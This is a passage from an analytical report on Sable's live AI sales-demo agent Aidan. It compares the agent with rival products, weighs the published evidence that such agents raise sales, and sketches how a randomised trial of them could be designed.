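- at 99.9% accuracy, 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96, so about one in 25 does.

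Results in *UI-CUBE* (2025) fit this pattern fairly well. Two agents finished 67% and 70% of simple tasks, which took people 5.6 steps on average. At the same success rate per step, they would finish 5% to 7% of the complex tasks, which took people 41.4 steps. They actually finished about 10%.

The formula greatly underestimates newer agents. If each of GPT-6 Astra's 19 actions succeeded 92.7% of the time, its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, it would complete about 24% of its OSWorld tasks without a mistake, but it scored 90.8%. Many of its actions are keystrokes, and the buttons in ordinary tasks may be easier to find than those in ScreenSpot-Pro. The agent can also look at the screen, notice a mistake and try again.

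An agent that gets 1% of clicks wrong has a 67% chance of completing a 40-click demo successfully if it can't repair its errors. If it repairs nine out of ten, its lasting error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of success rises to 96%. However, each repair takes time, and the buyer may watch it happen. Some actions, such as sending an email invitation to a real address, have no simple repair.

Before a call, Sable's staff or a client could rehearse a planned route many times, find the step that fails and fix it. *OSExpert* (2026) supports the idea that preparation helps. On its professional tasks, current agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts, partly because they made a new plan after every change on the screen. An agent that explored the software beforehand and learned skills from it narrowed the gap substantially.

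However, failures on rehearsed routes are not independent. If a product update moves a button, every demo that uses that button may fail at the same step until someone repairs the route. And if a buyer asks for something unplanned, the agent has to go back to working out each click, which is slower and less certain.

### Was Aidan impossible "even a few months ago"?

Sable said in its July 2026 release that its product "was not possible even a few months ago", and partly credited better vision and computer-use models. Those models had improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified in September 2025, according to gentic.news. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. The best models therefore passed the usual human reference score of 72.4% in the ten months before Sable's announcement.

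Browser agents were still slow. Browser Use, a company that makes them, tested Claude Fable 5 on 100 web tasks in June 2026. It passed 80 and averaged 6 minutes 53 seconds per task. The tasks were harder than opening a report, but no buyer would sit through many waits that long. A live demo in July 2026 must have depended on prepared routes, smaller and faster models, or both, as well as general progress.

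Longer tasks are still difficult. OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of long tasks, gives partial credit for unfinished work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with that credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Anthropic ran the test and, as Steel.dev notes, changed some of the tasks and the grading. A partly finished task is of little use in a demo, where a buyer who asked for the overtime report wants to see it.

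The best evidence against Sable's statement is that Supersonik had already launched a similar product. In September 2025, ten months before Sable's release, Parsers VC's *Supersonik Secures $5M Seed Funding, Launches AI-Powered Sales Revolution* described an agent that joined live video calls, presented real software and adapted the demo to the buyer. In August 2025, Sable was advertising for engineers to combine voice, video and browser navigation. Supersonik's launch notice doesn't show how well its agent worked, and buyers may not have shared control of the screen.

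Taken literally, Sable's statement is probably wrong, because companies were already building and selling agents that talked while showing software. But it is plausible that the models of 2026 made it much easier for agents to leave a planned route and recover from mistakes. Sable could support this narrower claim by running the same unscripted demos with models from 2025 and publishing the difference in results.

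## Which rival products give live demos, and how do they differ?

Supersonik, 1mind, Karumi and Naoma were selling live AI demos before Sable's announcement. Their agents talk with a buyer and show the client's software on screen. All of these products compete with human presenters and with cheaper formats that software companies have used for years.

### Videos, product tours and chatbots

A recorded video costs almost nothing to show again, and the company can check every word before publishing it. But a buyer like Elena, the clinic manager in the invented call, can't ask it about overtime. Runway, which makes AI video tools, describes a click-through tour as a tour of the product that someone captures once and viewers then explore. Elena can go through it at her own pace, but she can see only the captured screens. In a sandbox, a working version of the product with made-up data, she can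 try almost anything but has to find the overtime report herself.

According to CTech, most website chatbots answer questions through text and can't demonstrate a product, navigate it or work in it alongside the user.

Karumi's founders, writing on Product Hunt, a site for new technology products, called human demos "Demo 1.0", videos, sandboxes and tours "Demo 2.0", and live agents "Demo 3.0". Some companies combine live agents with the older formats, although the numbering suggests that live agents will replace them. Supademo sells an agent that asks the buyer about her needs and then picks a tour, video or document that the client has approved. *7 Best Karumi Alternatives for Agentic Demos (2026)*, by Iyear, who works for Supademo, puts the cost at about $0.80 to $1.41 for a 15-minute call. She argues that the worst Supademo's agent can do is show something less relevant, whereas a live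 agent might make a false claim. This understates the risk, because an agent that answers in its own words can misstate an approved document. But Supademo's agent can't get lost in the product while a buyer watches, and it avoids most of the delay of live clicking. It may well be enough for a simple product and routine questions.

### The main rivals

Much of the public comparison between these products comes from Naoma, which competes with all of them. Zakharov, its chief executive, said Naoma supports more than 80 languages in one comparison but 33 in another. The information on whether buyers can click in Supersonik and Karumi comes from Supademo, which is also a competitor.

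| Agent | Where the demo happens | Can the buyer click? | Face | Memory of each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan | Virtual machine, in a window on the client's website | Yes | Unclear | Promised, but not explained |
| Supersonik | Client's product, on a video call | No | Sources conflict | Yes, since June 2026 |
| 1mind | Website, client's product, or Zoom, Teams and Meet calls | Unclear | Photorealistic | On calls, the seller supplies the background |
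| Karumi | Client's product or a sandbox, on a video call | No | No | Not claimed |
| Naoma | Client's product in a browser; slides on the cheapest plan | Unclear | Human-like or a mascot | Yes |

### The live product or a prepared one

According to Zakharov, Supersonik's agent logs in to the client's real product. He and his colleagues wrote in Naoma's *Sable vs Karumi* (2026) that Karumi's agent can use either the live product or a sandbox. A live product shows the buyer what she would get, but a slow page or an outage will interrupt the demo, and a wrong click can do real damage.

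A prepared environment avoids much of this. The client can also fill it with believable data, which matters because an overtime report from an empty account shows nothing. But Iyear points out that demo environments need maintenance whenever the product's screens, data or sales message change.

Naoma's price list, *Pricing that scales with you*, says that on plans with a live product, its staff help the client set up a sandbox account. Naoma's agent therefore probably works through a demo account, as Aidan seems to, which weakens Zakharov's contrast between Sable's copy and Naoma's real product.

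Saleo, which makes software for sales demos, offers a compromise. Its system controls the data that appears inside the client's real product, so its agent can get the figures on a page directly instead of reading them from a screenshot. Saleo's *Introducing the AI Demo Agent* argues that agents without this access fail when a buyer departs from the planned demo. Saleo is promoting its own method, and models have become much better at reading screens, but direct access to the data should still save time and prevent some misread numbers. However, a client has to adopt Saleo's data system first.

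### A website window or a video call

Aidan appears in a window on the client's website, where the buyer can take over the mouse. Supademo says the agents from Supersonik and Karumi instead share their screens and operate the product while the buyer listens. Supademo has a reason to stress this difference, because it sells demos that buyers click through themselves. But Karumi also describes its product as a video call in which the agent opens tabs and moves around the software. With this design, the buyer can't explore the product, but the agent doesn't have to handle the buyer's clicks.

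1mind's newest product joins meetings that a human salesperson runs. 1mind's *Introducing The Ride-Along Superhuman* explains how it works on Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet:

1. Before the call, the salesperson invites the agent and types in who the buyer is, what she cares about and what she said last time.
2. The agent joins as a named participant in "Silent" mode, so it listens but doesn't speak.
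3. When the talk turns technical, the salesperson introduces the agent and switches it to "Active". It can then answer questions, present slides or control the cursor in a live demo.
4. The salesperson can send it private written instructions during the call, or silence it again.

Elena can't have this kind of demo at midnight, because it needs a meeting and a person to run it. But that person can take over when she asks for a discount or makes a complaint, and Sable hasn't explained what Aidan does in those cases. The "Silent" button is less useful against factual mistakes, because a salesperson who brings in the agent when a question is too technical may not recognise a wrong answer.

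1mind has described a policy for questions its agent can't answer. Its founder, Amanda Kahlow, told TechCrunch that the agent should repeat only approved sales material. Bort (2025), in *6Sense founder Amanda Kahlow raises $30 million for new human-replacement AI sales*, adds that the company trains the agent to say when it doesn't know, though this doesn't show how reliably it does so.

### Avatars

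1mind gives its agents a photorealistic face and voice, according to SiliconANGLE's *1mind launches with $30M to advance AI Superhumans for sales* (2025). Naoma offers human-like faces and cartoon mascots, while Karumi uses only a voice and the shared screen, according to Naoma.

Sources disagree about whether Supersonik has an avatar. Zakharov writes that it added avatars in May 2026 through a partnership with Runway. *Supersonik pricing and reviews (2026)* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), published two months later by another sales-software vendor, describes a synthetic voice with no avatar. Zakharov's account is more specific, and the avatar may be optional.

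A face gives the buyer something to look at while a page loads, and on a Zoom call it makes the agent look more like another participant. But the system has to generate lip movements in time with the speech, and the face takes up screen space that the product could use. Iyear warns that the avatar in a similar product, Storylane's RepX, may slow its responses slightly. Faces could also be temporary. Kahlow expects some buyers to send their own AI agents, which would simply exchange information with the seller's agent.

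### Remembering the buyer

If Elena returns after a week, an agent with memory can resume with the details of her 140 staff and her trouble with shift swaps. Supersonik introduced memory in June 2026, according to Zakharov, and Naoma includes it in every plan. 1mind's meeting agent depends on notes the salesperson types in. In May 2026 it couldn't yet fetch the buyer's history from Salesforce, a customer database, though 1mind planned to add this.

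Memory helps only if the agent recognises the right person. Two managers at Elena's company might open the same demo link, and she may not want her colleague to hear what she said about the budget. Old facts can also mislead. The company may have bought two more clinics since they last spoke, so the agent should check the number before building an example around it.

### Funding and prices

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Supersonik's seed round, according to Harme's *Supersonik secures USD $5 million to launch AI demo agent* (2025). 1mind's $30 million Series A, which Bort reported in November 2025, brought its total funding to $40 million. Karumi went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in autumn 2025 and had a team of five, according to Y Combinator's *Karumi*. Naoma, a competitor, puts Karumi's funding at $500,000, which matches Y Combinator's standard investment.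 Naoma's comparisons list its rivals' funding but not its own.

| Company | Disclosed funding | Price of a live product demo |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | At least $45 million (July 2026) | Not published |
| 1mind | $40 million (November 2025) | Reportedly from about $100,000 a year |
| Supersonik | $5 million (September 2025) | Quoted to each client |
| Karumi | $500,000 (August 2026) | Quoted to each client (November 2026) |
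| Naoma | Not stated | From $900 a month, or $750 if billed annually |

Naoma advertises a starting price of $299 a month, but that plan shows only slides and screenshots. An agent that operates the live product costs $900 a month, billed quarterly, so the smallest payment is $2,700 unless the client commits to a year.

As recently as August 2026, Karumi charged $900 a month for one agent in one language, the same price as Naoma's live demos. When Naoma claimed that month to have the lowest published entry price, it was therefore comparing the price of its slides with the price of Karumi's live demos. Iyear found that Karumi had stopped publishing prices by November.

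The figure for 1mind is less certain because Iyear got it by asking 1mind's own sales agent, but it fits Kahlow's statement to TechCrunch that the average contract is worth six figures. $100,000 would cover about 11 years of Naoma's cheapest live plan.

Companies also count demos differently, which makes prices hard to compare. Naoma counts a demo only if the buyer stays for at least three minutes. Its $900 plan includes 100 of these, or $9 each, but the fee doesn't drop if fewer buyers stay, so 30 demos would cost $30 each. Storylane charges by website traffic, starting at $2,000 a month for up to 20,000 visitors. At 20,000 visitors, each conversation costs $10 if one visitor in 100 talks to the agent, or $100 if one in 1,000 does. 1mind charges a flat price per session for its meeting agent, so a buyer with many questions doesn't cost the client more.

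Self-service lets a small company try an agent without a long negotiation. But the client does more of the work, and Naoma limits its self-service plan to ten steps, each a single slide, image or page. Negotiated deals suit larger companies that want the vendor to build the demo and pass a security review. 1mind says its meeting agent takes four to six weeks to set up.

Supersonik's chief executive, Daniel Carmona, promised buyers demos with "no forms, waitlists, or back-and-forth" when he announced the company's funding, but Zakharov found that Supersonik's own pricing page was a form requesting a consultation. Sable has a waiting list of its own, with more than 150 companies on it, according to Sequoia Capital.

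### Was Aidan the first?

In its release, Sable calls Aidan the first AI employee "built to lead customer interactions end-to-end" and the first "powered by real-time computer use, vision, and voice". "AI employee" has no agreed meaning, so testing what Aidan does is more useful than judging whether it was first.

In September 2025, a month before Sable's reported founding, Supersonik announced an agent that gives live demos of real software and said it already had several customers. It planned to extend the agent to onboarding, support and contract renewals. Karumi launched its own live demo agent that autumn.

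The "end-to-end" claim is also doubtful. In November 2025, Bort reported that 1mind had been supplying its agent for about a year, and that the agent could handle website enquiries, act as the sales engineer on calls and help new customers set up. 1mind still left the relationship with large buyers to human account executives, but Sable doesn't assign closing to Aidan either. It is less clear whether 1mind's early agents operated live software or only presented prepared material.

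SalesCloser AI, an older product, is a weaker precedent. Product Hunt's *Do you use SalesCloser.ai?* describes agents that give demos by sharing a screen on Zoom, but clients build these demos from preset steps that can include screen recordings, according to Sales Closer AI's *Custom Sales Demo*.

Sable's rivals make similar claims. Naoma launched in March 2026 as the "first video agent" for conversational demos, according to Product Hunt's *Naoma AI Demo Agent*. Two months later, 1mind called its meeting agent the first AI to join live sales calls as a visible participant that speaks to the buyer. Supersonik had announced an agent for live video calls eight months earlier, but it ran the call without a human salesperson.

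Sable might have a better claim to be the first to let the buyer and the agent share control, but Saleo probably offered this before Sable's announcement. Saleo's agent lets buyers click and explore the product alongside it, according to the marketing news site Martechvibe, and Saleo had an agent before its acquisition in June 2026.

An even narrower claim might be true, that Aidan is the first demo agent to share control with a buyer while using vision to follow the screen. Saleo's agent relies on data that Saleo puts into the product. This is a real technical difference, because an agent that reads the screen could work with software that nobody has specially prepared. To prove the claim, Sable would have to publish the date of its first shared session with a real buyer and show that no rival had done the same by then.

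### Competition from clients and larger software companies

Sable's two named customers, Notion and Decagon, both make AI agents. Aidan explains Notion's custom agents and Decagon's agent-building platform to those companies' customers, according to Sequoia Capital. Lazarus named Notion's agents as competition for Sable, although an agent that works on a customer's documents can't automatically sell software to a stranger. Notion would have to add and maintain live speech and sales knowledge.

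A software maker has a large advantage in building a demo agent for its own product. To show a product's reports page, Aidan has to find it on the screen and click on it. Notion's engineers could let their agent open the page directly through the product's code, which would remove much of the delay and many of the errors. They would also need to support only one product, whereas Sable has to prepare Aidan for each new client.

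Decagon may be closer to having the parts needed for a demo agent, since it already sells agents that talk to its clients' customers. In March 2026, *User memory* (Jiang, 2026) described a Decagon feature that carries context about each user from one conversation to the next. Decagon still uses Aidan, perhaps because building a demo agent would distract its engineers from customer service.

The large sales-software companies are in a similar position. Salesforce sells ready-made agents for sales and renewals and holds its clients' customer records, which a demo agent could use to prepare for a call. Yet Zakharov reports that Salesforce's own sales development teams use Supersonik. HubSpot's two founders invested in Sable, but the company has used both Supersonik and 1mind. These companies could be testing several suppliers before choosing one or building their own demo agents, so being customers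 doesn't rule them out as future competitors.

Established demo companies are moving faster. On 9 June 2026, Consensus, which sells demo automation software, bought Saleo and completed its purchase of Peel, which makes a conversational agent. Navattic and Storylane, which started with click-through tours, have added agents to their products. Iyear notes that clients of these companies keep their demo libraries even if the way the agent works later changes. The companies can also offer agents to existing customers, while Sable still has to win most of its customers.

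1mind also gets potential customers from Drift, a website chatbot that the sales-software companies Clari and Salesloft are closing down. In March 2026, the two companies named 1mind as Drift's only AI successor, and they now refer Drift's clients to 1mind, according to Zakharov. Those clients already use software to talk to website visitors, so they are likely buyers for a demo agent.

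## How good is the evidence that AI-run demos work?

Neither Sable nor its rivals have published figures showing whether a demo agent brings in more sales, which is what buyers mainly want to know. They have published customer names, conversation lengths and meeting counts, mostly in their own marketing. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on AI agents that interview job applicants.

### Sable's customers

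Sequoia Capital says Aidan explains Notion's custom agents and Decagon's agent-building platform to real customers, and Sable says some large public companies use it too. None of the public accounts, including Zakharov's, gives the number of calls Aidan handles, so it could be handling a few dozen a week at Notion or thousands.

These accounts come from Sable itself, from one of its investors and from a competitor. The release quotes Sable's chief executive and two of its investors but no customer. Lazarus and The Next Web reported the deployments as fact without quoting anyone at Notion or Decagon, while CTech attributed them to Sable. Sequoia has an interest in both Sable and Notion, having co-led a funding round for Notion in 2021. Venture capital firms often introduce the companies they back to one another, and a customer gained through such an introduction is weaker evidence that Aidan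 works than one that chose it after trying several products. It is unclear how Notion came to use Aidan, or whether any of Sable's investors own part of Decagon.

The two names are still some evidence that Aidan works. Notion and Decagon make AI agents themselves, so their engineers should recognise a poor one, and a bad demo would embarrass them in front of their own customers. Either company could also have publicly contradicted Sable if the claim were false. Aidan probably works well enough for at least some calls, but this doesn't show that it wins Notion more business than a good video would.

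Sequoia reported a waiting list of more than 150 companies, but this is weaker evidence. Joining a list takes almost no effort, and some of those companies may only want to see what Aidan does. The list may also be long because Sable's small staff can set up only a few clients at a time. Sable hasn't said how many companies from the list have signed paid contracts.

As of August 2026, Zakharov had found no independent reviews of Sable or Supersonik on Product Hunt or on the software review sites G2 and Capterra. Naoma averaged 4.9 out of 5 on G2. Iyear points out in *Naoma Alternatives* that most published comparisons of Naoma come from vendors that rank themselves first. She tried the products she could get access to, but her comparison includes an agent from her employer, Supademo.

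### What Sable's rivals have reported

Supersonik's figures mostly describe reach. According to Zakharov, summarising Supersonik's own customer stories, Salesforce gave the agent to more than 250 sales development staff, and a HubSpot campaign in May 2026 reached over 80,000 customers. The longest sessions in that campaign lasted more than an hour. Supersonik's job advertisement *Founding GTM Engineer* also names both companies as customers.

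A campaign can "reach" someone who receives an email and never opens it. Typical sessions can't be judged from the longest ones. The Salesforce figure counts employees with access, who may use the agent often, rarely or only to learn about new products. Supersonik's investors include people from Salesforce, so a personal connection may have helped it win this customer too.

Salesforce (2026) also reported results for Piper, a different AI agent that talks to visitors on its website. Piper had a 6% conversion rate and booked more than 60 meetings a week, on a site that thousands of prospective customers visit every day. Even at 2,000 visitors a day, 60 meetings a week would be about 0.4% of visitors, so the 6% must refer to a smaller group, such as people who talked to Piper, or to an easier step than booking a meeting.

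Naoma has published the most detail, chiefly about one client. AiSDR sells software that finds possible buyers and writes to them, and it put Naoma's agent on its website. Naoma's *AiSDR turns anonymous traffic into 8-minute product conversations* gives these results:

- 53% of demos lasted at least three minutes, and a quarter passed ten minutes;
- the average was eight minutes;
- in 36% of demos, the agent reached a verdict on whether the visitor was a suitable buyer;
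- 13% ended with a booked call;
- one visitor took out a paid subscription without speaking to a person.

Naoma doesn't give the number of demos, so the one sale could have come from 50 or 5,000. The case study gives two time frames for some results, the "first month" and "after 4 months".

The booking rate is also inconsistent. In *AI Demo Agent Statistics 2026*, Zakharov (2026) wrote that 6% of AiSDR's demos ended with a meeting and 21% produced a qualified lead. The 21% is compatible with the case study, because some of the verdicts counted in its 36% would have been rejections. But the 6% is less than half the case study's booking rate of 13%. The two figures may cover different periods or different kinds of meeting, though Zakharov attributes his to the same case study. His subtitle also refers to findings from more than 50,000 demos, but the engagement and booking rates come from AiSDR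 alone.

Session length is hard to interpret even when the number is right. Almost half of AiSDR's visitors left within three minutes, so a minority of long sessions must have pulled the average up to eight. Zakharov contrasts this average with Consensus's figure of 5 minutes 14 seconds for the time buyers spend watching a recorded demo. But a conversation usually takes longer than a video to convey the same facts, because the visitor asks questions and waits while the agent finds a page, so some of the extra time may reflect slow software rather than interest.

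AiSDR's visitors gave the demos an average rating of 6.0 out of 6. The average includes only visitors who chose to leave a rating, and someone who closed the window after 20 seconds was unlikely to leave one. Naoma also reports that 77% of users praised how its agent handles interruptions. Zakharov called this praise "unprompted" in one article but attributed it to "surveyed end users" in another. If the survey asked about interruptions, such praise would be much more likely.

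A review by a Naoma client, the software company UXPressia, is more informative because it includes a complaint. After about a month, the reviewer wrote on Product Hunt that 10–15% of people who saw the demo button had started a demo and that the agent had closed its first deals without a salesperson. The reviewer also complained that the switch from showing the product to qualifying the buyer was abrupt, like a "gear change". Zakharov rounds the start rate up to about 15% of visitors, without saying that the client counted only people who saw the button.

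### From a started demo to an extra sale

Zakharov compares that 15% with the 1–2% of visitors who he says complete a typical "book a demo" form. But starting an AI demo takes one click, while completing the form means giving contact details and committing to a meeting.

Comparing meetings per visitor would be fairer. AiSDR's start rate isn't public, so the table below multiplies the start rates of two other Naoma clients, UXPressia and the hotel-technology company Hoteza, by the two booking rates reported for AiSDR.

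| Share of visitors who start a demo | Meetings per 100 visitors if 13% of demos lead to one | If 6% do |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (UXPressia) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 6.5% (Hoteza) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Three of the four results are below the one to two meetings per 100 visitors that the form produces, and the best only matches the top of that range. The comparison is rough because it combines rates from different companies. It may also understate the agent's value, since visitors who book after seeing the product should be better prospects than those who have only filled in a form, and some visitors may buy without a meeting. But Naoma's own figures are consistent with its agent producing many more demos and no more meetings.

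More meetings might not lead to more sales either. Suppose ten visitors a month have already decided to buy a vendor's scheduling software. If the vendor installs a demo agent and all ten talk to it before they pay, the agent's records will include ten sales, though the vendor has gained none. Similarly, the AiSDR customer who subscribed after an AI demo might have subscribed after watching a video instead.

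Zakharov also cites a figure from Consensus that has the same problem. Deals in which people view a demo nine or more times close more than 55% of the time. Serious buyers have more reason to rewatch a demo and send it to colleagues, so the figure isn't evidence that repeated viewing makes anyone more likely to buy.

Before-and-after comparisons can't fully solve this, because an advertising campaign or a price change in the same month could also affect how visitors behave. Naoma's *We Replaced Our 'Talk to Sales' Form With an AI Demo Agent* describes a rise in the share of visitors who started a demo, from low single digits towards double digits. It adds that the agent didn't replace Naoma's sales team. In *Do AI Sales Agents Actually Work?* (2026), Naoma acknowledges that no vendor has yet published a close rate, the share of demos or deals that end in a purchase.

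### Experiments on AI agents that interview and sell

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so each group should contain about the same number of the ten determined buyers. A large difference in later sales would then probably come from the agent.

The strongest experiment on AI voice agents is about job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and the recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, had built the AI interviewer itself, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

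Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, so for every 100 offers made after human interviews, a group of the same size would get about 112 after AI interviews. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise, which is a reason to be wary of salespeople's confident forecasts about demo agents, favourable or not. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that more of the AI group also started work and stayed, and that those hired were no less productive.

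The transcripts suggest an explanation. The AI adapted to each applicant, but its interviews were more structured and more alike than the human recruiters', and this was associated with collecting more information relevant to hiring. Some of the variation among human interviewers makes applicants harder to compare.

This result probably applies best to qualification, where Aidan also gathers answers for a person to use. It applies less well to the demo itself, because the interviewer didn't have to operate a product while talking, and an applicant who wants a job has a stronger reason to stay on the call than a buyer does.

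The interviews also had drawbacks that would matter in sales. Technical faults disrupted about 7% of them, applicants rated the AI as significantly less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Naoma reports technical problems in under 2% of its sessions, but it may define a fault differently. If salespeople had to spend twice as long reading Aidan's reports, a client would lose some of the time Aidan saved.

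Experiments in online shops are closer to selling, though most of them test text-based AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven experiments in which an online retailer added generative AI to existing work while keeping prices and other conditions the same. One tested a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before a purchase. In the others, the AI worked mostly in the background, so they provide little evidence of how buyers respond to an AI that talks to them. Approving business software may also take several people months, whereas shoppers often decide alone within minutes.

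Tests of sales skill in simulated conversations are less direct evidence. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a benchmark by Su and colleagues that compared 15 AI models with junior to intermediate human salespeople but doesn't estimate how many real customers would buy. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* also cites 2023 work by Yang and colleagues, who found a commercial penalty when people think an agent cares only about profit. An agent that pushes every buyer to purchase could therefore score well for persuasion and still lose customers.

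### What buyers tell surveys

Surveys by the research firm Gartner seem to offer mixed support for demo agents. In March 2026, 67% of business buyers preferred to buy without a sales representative, up from 61% a year earlier, according to Zakharov. But Naoma also cites a Gartner finding that 69% of buyers turn to sales representatives to check AI-generated information.

The two findings are compatible. A buyer like Elena, the clinic manager in the invented call, might want to explore scheduling software alone at midnight and then ask a person whether the overtime feature works as the AI described. If many buyers do this, a demo agent would change what they discuss on the call with a person, but they would still need that call.

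Neither question is about agents like Aidan. "Without a sales representative" could mean a clear website, a price list and a free trial. A buyer who wants to avoid a sales pitch may not welcome one from software. Zakharov interprets the 67% as a refusal to schedule a call, which suits a company that sells unscheduled demos, but the percentage doesn't show buyers' reasons. People also don't always do what they tell surveys they will. Sable's chief executive, Nim Ravid, expects some resistance and told Lazarus that buyers are still scarred by years of bad chatbots.

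### The missing trial

Sable or one of its clients could test Aidan directly. When a visitor asks to see the product, the website would assign her at random to Aidan, a form for booking a human demo, or a recorded tour. The client would count purchases and cancellations in each group.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) is a useful example of how to test AI-run demos, although it studied text chat in online shops. From 1 May to 30 September 2026, the researchers randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to Javo (an AI agent trained on commercial conversations), a leading general AI model, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got human chat instead. Both AI agents used the same chat window, greeting and notice that the visitor was talking to AI, so only the model differed. The researchers also recorded activity on every site for two months before any agent appeared.

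The researchers used revenue per visitor to compare the site with and without the agent. This measure includes everyone who came to the site, even people who ignored the agent or left at once. A trial of Aidan should also count every visitor. If it counted only people who stayed for three minutes, it would compare Aidan's most interested visitors with everyone who saw the form.

A trial of business software would need some changes:

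- **Assign whole companies.** Elena and her accountant may both visit the site before their company buys. If Elena met Aidan and the accountant got the form, nobody could tell which of them had led to the sale.
- **Wait long enough.** A purchase may take months, and a customer on an annual contract may not cancel until it ends. If Aidan wrongly promised Elena that the product connects to her payroll program, the sale would look like a success until she left.
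- **Separate office hours from nights.** *Selling in the Wild* compared AI with human chat only while staff were on duty. Aidan's availability at midnight is a real advantage, but a client should know how much of any gain comes from the hours and how much from the quality of the demo.

The trial would also need a lot of visitors. If *p₁* is the share who buy in one group and *p₂* the share in another, the number needed in each group is roughly:

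*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (the trial's "power") and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (its "significance level"). For a rise from 5% to 6%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1039 ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 visitors per group.

| Rise in the share who buy | Visitors needed per group |
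|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,150 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | about 86,000 |

With three groups, detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 24,500 visitors. At 1,000 demo requests a week, recruiting them would take nearly six months, plus any wait for purchases and cancellations. Assigning whole companies to groups would require even more visitors, because colleagues tend to make the same decision. A pilot with 200 visitors per group could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a rise from 5% to 13%.

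Aidan could also be worth buying if it sold only as much as a person but cost less. Zakharov reports that Consensus, which sells demo software, puts the cost of a human-run demo at $288 to $330. The trial would then have to rule out a meaningful loss of sales. Showing that Aidan's sales rate was no more than one percentage point below a human rate of 5% would take about 7,500 visitors per group, nearly as many as detecting the rise to 6%.

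## Why did investors put $45 million into Sable?

Sequoia and 8VC backed Sable before anyone had published proof that demo agents increase sales. They probably saw usage and revenue figures that Sable keeps private. In public, they have argued more broadly that AI has improved faster than companies have learned to use it, and that an agent like Aidan can do the explaining.

### The "diffusion gap"

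Sequoia Capital sees a gap between what AI can do and what most businesses do with it. AI labs release new abilities every month, while large companies are still absorbing last year's. Sequoia argues that better models alone won't close the gap, because customers also need help understanding what a product could do for them. Ideally, a software company would put its best product expert in every conversation, but it has too few experts. Aidan would give every prospect that attention.

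The argument fits Notion well. A team that already keeps its documents in Notion doesn't have to move its data or approve a new supplier before it tries Notion's custom agents, but it may not know what to ask an agent to do. A demo that built an agent for the team's weekly report could largely solve that problem.

Other buyers have problems that a demo can't fix. Elena, the clinic manager in the invented call, could understand the scheduling software perfectly and still be unable to use it because it can't send hours to her accountant's payroll program. The research firm Mordor Intelligence's *Agentic AI* lists obstacles to adoption, including staff without the right skills, resistance to new ways of working, the cost of computing, and systems that don't work together. Aidan could help with the skills gap, especially during onboarding. Mordor Intelligence's *Agentic AI Development Platform*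 adds security gaps, old systems that are hard to connect, and unclear returns. It also says vendors who can't show good security controls often face longer sales cycles.

Some customers may understand AI agents well enough but find them lacking. Kesslen reported in *AI agents still act like ‘Day 1 employees,’ Glean CEO says* that Glean's co-founder, Jain, thinks agents behave like new recruits even with the right data. Jain also said that companies under pressure to adopt AI sometimes had no time to lay the foundations. Glean sells software that supplies agents with company knowledge, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, as Sequoia has in its own.

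Spending patterns also suggest that much of the work comes after the demo. Mordor Intelligence expects revenue from services around AI agents to grow faster than software revenue, and consultants often charge more than the initial licence costs. This is consistent with Sequoia's claim, which is only that intelligence isn't the sole bottleneck. Poor understanding is probably a large obstacle for new features in software a customer already has, and a smaller one for products that need new connections and a security review. Neither Sequoia nor Mordor has measured how many purchases fail for each reason.

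### "Why now?" and the Stripe comparison

Lonsdale wrote in *A Summer of AI in San Francisco* that 8VC first asks of any company, "Why now?" He thinks the best answers point to a change in technology that makes a new kind of product possible, and for Sable he cites real-time computer use and vision. In Sable's release, he said that software companies had depended for decades on sales teams, solutions engineers and forward-deployed engineers, and that AI can now automate large parts of this work.

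This explains the timing better than the choice of Sable, because Supersonik, 1mind and the other rivals can rent the same improved models. Sable has also advertised for forward-deployed engineers, so some of the work Lonsdale describes has moved from the client to Sable.

Lazarus wrote that the demo in which Aidan switched between three languages "changed [Maguire's] mind on Sable". Maguire said it reminded him of "what Stripe did for payments". Stripe lets a business accept card payments by adding a little code to its website, without negotiating separately with banks. Maguire presumably meant that Sable could let any company rent a demo system and switch it on. The comparison is high praise, since Sequoia was an early investor in Stripe.

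Stripe and Sable both earn more as their clients grow, because Stripe takes a fee on each payment and Sable charges by usage. But a card payment works in much the same way for a bookshop and a hotel, so Stripe can serve both with little help from its staff, while Sable has to build a Brain for each client. A shop also knows within seconds whether a payment has gone through, whereas a false promise from Aidan might go unnoticed for months. The self-service platform Sable is planning would make the comparison more convincing.

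One impressive demo is also weak evidence of reliability. The Next Web wrote that many AI start-ups have promised to turn a compelling demo into a dependable replacement for sales engineers, but few have done it.

### "Services are the new software"

Lazarus connected the deal to an argument by another Sequoia partner, Julien Bek, who advises founders in Sequoia Capital's *Services* to sell finished work instead of tools. A company might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to use it. A start-up that closes the books itself can compete for the $120,000. Bek puts spending on services at six dollars for every dollar spent on software.

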